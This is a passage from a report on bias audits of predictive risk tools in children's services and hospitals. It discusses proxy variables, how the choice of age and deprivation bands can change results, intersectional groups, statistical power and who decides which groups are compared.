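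Other models have many more columns that can stand in for a missing one. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran an audit procedure on simulated patients for 16 diseases, so they knew which disparities the data contained. They left all 15 sensitive characteristics, including area deprivation, race and sex, out of the models. Error rates still differed by 54 percentage points between the best- and worst-served deprivation groups, because other columns, such as clinical measurements, varied with deprivation. Leaving out indigenous status in Latin America also had no effect, just as deleting age would have had none in Leicestershire.

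Deleting a feature can even increase the number of missed cases. Suppose 100 girls and 400 boys have each been excluded from school once, and 40% of the girls but only 20% of the boys need help. With a cut-off of 30% risk, a model that uses gender flags the girls and finds the 40 who need help. A model without gender can't separate the girls from the boys, so it gives all 500 children the average risk, (40 + 80) / 500 = 24%, and flags none of them.

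Whether a council may use gender in this way is a legal question as well as a statistical one, so many developers will leave it out of the model whatever the statistical case. They can still keep it for the audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommended that the ministry record indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only, outside the model. The English councils that removed gender and ethnicity from their NEET checklists would need to keep recording both for evaluation, or they will be unable to check whether the removal changed anything.

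### Features chosen from the results

The most important finding in Leicestershire came from a comparison that Lima Neto and colleagues added after looking at the data. They compared the children who had received some action with the rest, feature by feature. Average age and past attendance differed. The other features differed by less than 2%, and the team did not examine them further.

If the team had compared children only by gender and deprivation, it would have called the some-action model free of bias, even though the model missed 38% of the youngest children, compared with 3% of the oldest.

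The screen can overlook some groups, though. It looks for groups whose outcomes differ, but a model can also miss cases in a group because its records are thin, even when the group's outcomes are the same as everyone else's. The screen also hardly ever picks up rare groups. Only about 1% of the records show a child in a pupil referral unit, a type of school for pupils who can't attend a mainstream one. If the share were three times as high in one outcome group as in the other, say 1.5% against 0.5%, the difference would be only one percentage point, too small to put these units on the list. The same goes for home-educated children (1–2% of the records) and children missing from education (2–3%).

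Choosing groups by result also risks chance findings when there are many features to try. The age gap was too large to be a chance finding, but the method did produce a redundant second finding, because the "low attendance" group consisted almost entirely of children too young to have an attendance record.

It is more worrying when an auditor drops a comparison after seeing the results than when an auditor adds one. An added comparison usually makes the tool look worse, and readers can judge it for themselves, but they cannot see a comparison that a developer ran and left out. Developers could search for groups in one part of the data and test them in another. The Leicestershire team already had separate training and test records.

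### Where to draw the bands

Age and deprivation are continuous, so an auditor has to cut them into bands, and the position of the cut can decide the result. Leicestershire's no-action model shows this with real figures. Among children who had received no action, the model failed to recognise 36% of those under 7.5, 56% of those aged 7.5 to 12.5 and 23% of those over 12.5. Suppose the team had used two bands instead of three:

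- With a single cut at 7.5, the rates are 36% for younger children and 38% for older ones. The *p*-value is about 0.7, and the team's rule would have cleared the model of age bias.
- With a single cut at 12.5, the rates are 45% and 23%, a gap far too large to be chance.

The same is true of the deprivation classes. The next table shows the support model's missed cases with the five IDACI classes split into two groups at each possible point.

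| Classes compared | Missed in lower-numbered classes | Missed in higher-numbered classes | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with 2–5 | 18.8% | 17.0% | 0.47 |
| 1–2 with 3–5 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 0.01 |
| 1–3 with 4–5 | 18.1% | 16.3% | 0.40 |
| 1–4 with 5 | 17.8% | 15.9% | 0.45 |

A deprivation gap appears only when the classes are split after class 2, so an auditor could produce or hide the gap by choosing where to split them. Auditors can avoid choosing a cut-off by testing for a trend across all the classes or, for age, by modelling the miss rate as a smooth curve.

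If auditors need age bands, the bands should match how services are organised. The paper gives no reason for dividing them at 7.5 and 12.5. English children start school at four or five and move to secondary school at about 11. The youngest band therefore mixes babies, whom a school-based dataset barely covers, with seven-year-olds who have two or three years of school records. If the model misses babies much more often than seven-year-olds, the band's 38% miss rate is not accurate for either group.

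Auditors also choose between local and national deprivation bands. The team's classes appear to be local fifths. A rough calculation from the average IDACI in the file and its spread suggests that the poorest fifth would start at about 0.2, so up to four in five children in some of those neighbourhoods would not be in income-deprived families. Local fifths give groups of equal size, which helps the statistics, but in a fairly well-off county they compare places that aren't very different. National fifths would make the result comparable with other councils but would leave a small group in the most deprived band.

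Very small groups pose a different problem because their rates are unstable. Children whose gender was recorded as "other" had the highest FNR of any gender in the support model and the lowest, 0.08, in the some-action model. The group totals imply that each model missed exactly one of these children, out of 3 for the support model and 13 for the some-action model.

### Young girls in poor areas

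A tool can treat girls and boys equally, and poor and better-off areas equally, and still fail one combination of the two. Suppose 100 children in each of these four groups need help:

| | Poorer areas | Better-off areas | All areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls missed | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 25% |
| Boys missed | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 25% |
| All children | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Girls in poorer areas are four times as likely to be missed as boys in the same areas, but an audit that compares only by gender or only by area shows no difference.

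The audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, found a milder version of this in practice. False negatives were 5–6% overall for both sexes. When Galdon Clavell and Magaard split the 2,874 records by sex and age together, women under 60 fell outside the auditors' limit for missed cases. Alerts were also correct for 68% of flagged men aged 18 to 39, compared with 39% of flagged women of that age. The auditors excluded patients under 18 because the hospital had so few, so the results don't cover children.

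Each added characteristic splits the data into smaller groups. Two genders, three age bands and five deprivation classes make 30 combinations. The 577 girls in Leicestershire's test set who had received Early Help support would average 38 in each of their 15 groups. A standard test comparing two groups of that size would detect a difference in miss rates four times in five only if the rates were at least about 24 percentage points apart. None of the published audits of children's tools reports this three-way split, and with one county's data it would reveal only very large differences.

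Raw rates for such small groups also mislead in the other direction. If a model missed 4 of the 8 young girls in one class, the 50% miss rate would probably be the most alarming figure in the audit, but it could easily be due to chance. Statisticians often adjust for this by pulling each group's rate towards the average, with smaller groups pulled further. If the average miss rate is 17% and the auditor gives it the weight of 40 children, the estimate for this group becomes (4 + 6.8) / 48, or about 23%. A group with 100 missed of 200 would have an estimate of 45%. Auditors can usually estimate the weight from the data. The method doesn't make up for having so few children, but it stops the smallest groups from dominating the list.

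### Three readings of a clean result

An audit may find no significant gap because there is none, because the auditor looked at the wrong features, or because the groups were too small. Roy and colleagues point out that the printed output is the same in all three cases. Their patients were simulated, so they could check which explanation was correct.

The researchers measured the gap for each characteristic as the largest difference in error rates between any two groups. They then calculated the smallest gap they could reliably detect, using the number of people with the outcome in the smallest group. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 16 diseases.

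| Characteristic | Largest gap | People with the outcome in the smallest group | Detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area deprivation | 0.54 | 7 | 0.67 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.27 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.19 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.11 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.03 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 0.70 | 3 | 1.02 | Not tested |

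The tests found no significant disparity by age or sex for any disease. The result for sex was fair, since the researchers had built no disparity by sex into the data and the observed gap was tiny. But the observed gap by age, 11 points, was a third of the smallest gap the data could detect, so the test was unlikely to find it. The way people are grouped matters a lot. The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but reached significance less often, because the data had five racial groups and the smallest was very small.

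The combined groups had the largest gaps and the weakest evidence. A detectable gap of 1.02 means that the test could not reliably detect a difference even if the tool caught everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The researchers had named three combinations in advance but had set no minimum group size, so they reported these gaps without claiming them as findings.

The detectable gap is a rough guide. Gaps by area deprivation were significant for all 16 diseases although the average gap was below the supposed limit, probably because the largest gap did not always involve the smallest group and the tests pooled three sets of patients. Roy and colleagues would treat any characteristic with a gap below its limit as underpowered, which covers 12 of their 15. That is too severe if it leads readers to dismiss gaps that the tests did find. The ratio between the observed and detectable gaps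 is more useful as a warning when a test finds no significant gap.

The second reading, that the check tested the wrong features, is harder to detect. Another part of their procedure tested whether a gap came from the model or from errors in the labels by changing the columns that the auditor suspected of standing in for the sensitive characteristic and measuring how far the predictions moved. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When the researchers gave it the wrong list of columns, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and it gave no warning. The patients were simulated, so these figures show how the procedure fails but not how common such gaps are in real services.

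### Who draws up the list

In Leicestershire, the people who built the models also chose which groups to compare. The county council supplied the records, some of the funding and one of the researchers. Developers know the data best but have the least reason to look for problems. Agencies control what outsiders can examine. The Chilean ministry, for example, refused to release the sex and age of the children it was handling. Outside auditors are freer to choose in principle, but the Danish team was largely limited to the nine features in the formula it had obtained.

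Families rarely have a say in these choices. The clearest exception among these tools is in Oregon, where foster parents and young people who had been in care helped to choose the fairness measure as part of a working group. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that affected people should influence a system's objectives before it is deployed, not only report harm afterwards. They want audits to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and who can contest the result. They note that the EU's AI Act encourages involving affected groups in its rights assessments only "where appropriate".

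Their proposal mainly concerns a system's purpose, but it also applies to choosing groups. Parents and care leavers may know of groups that the data do not record, such as children who move between councils or who care for a disabled parent. An audit could not compare those groups unless they were recorded, so families would need a say before developers collect the data. Consultation is also biased, because the families who take part are unlikely to be those whom services have never met.

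Auditors could avoid some of these problems by writing down the list of groups before anyone sees the results. The What Works team did something similar in English children's services when it set its pass mark of 0.65 before testing the models. Besides naming the groups, auditors would have to set the bands, the smallest group worth testing, the gap the service would tolerate and the few combinations that matter most. The simulated audit had no rule for minimum group size, which left its largest gaps untested.

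A fixed list can also leave out important groups, and a developer could use it as an excuse not to look further. Leicestershire's list would probably have included only gender and deprivation. Medical researchers usually keep a second list, open to anything that turns up along the way, and report those findings as provisional until new records confirm them. The age gap in Leicestershire would have started on that second list. The records in that study end in August 2022, so the council should by now have four more years of decisions to test the finding on.
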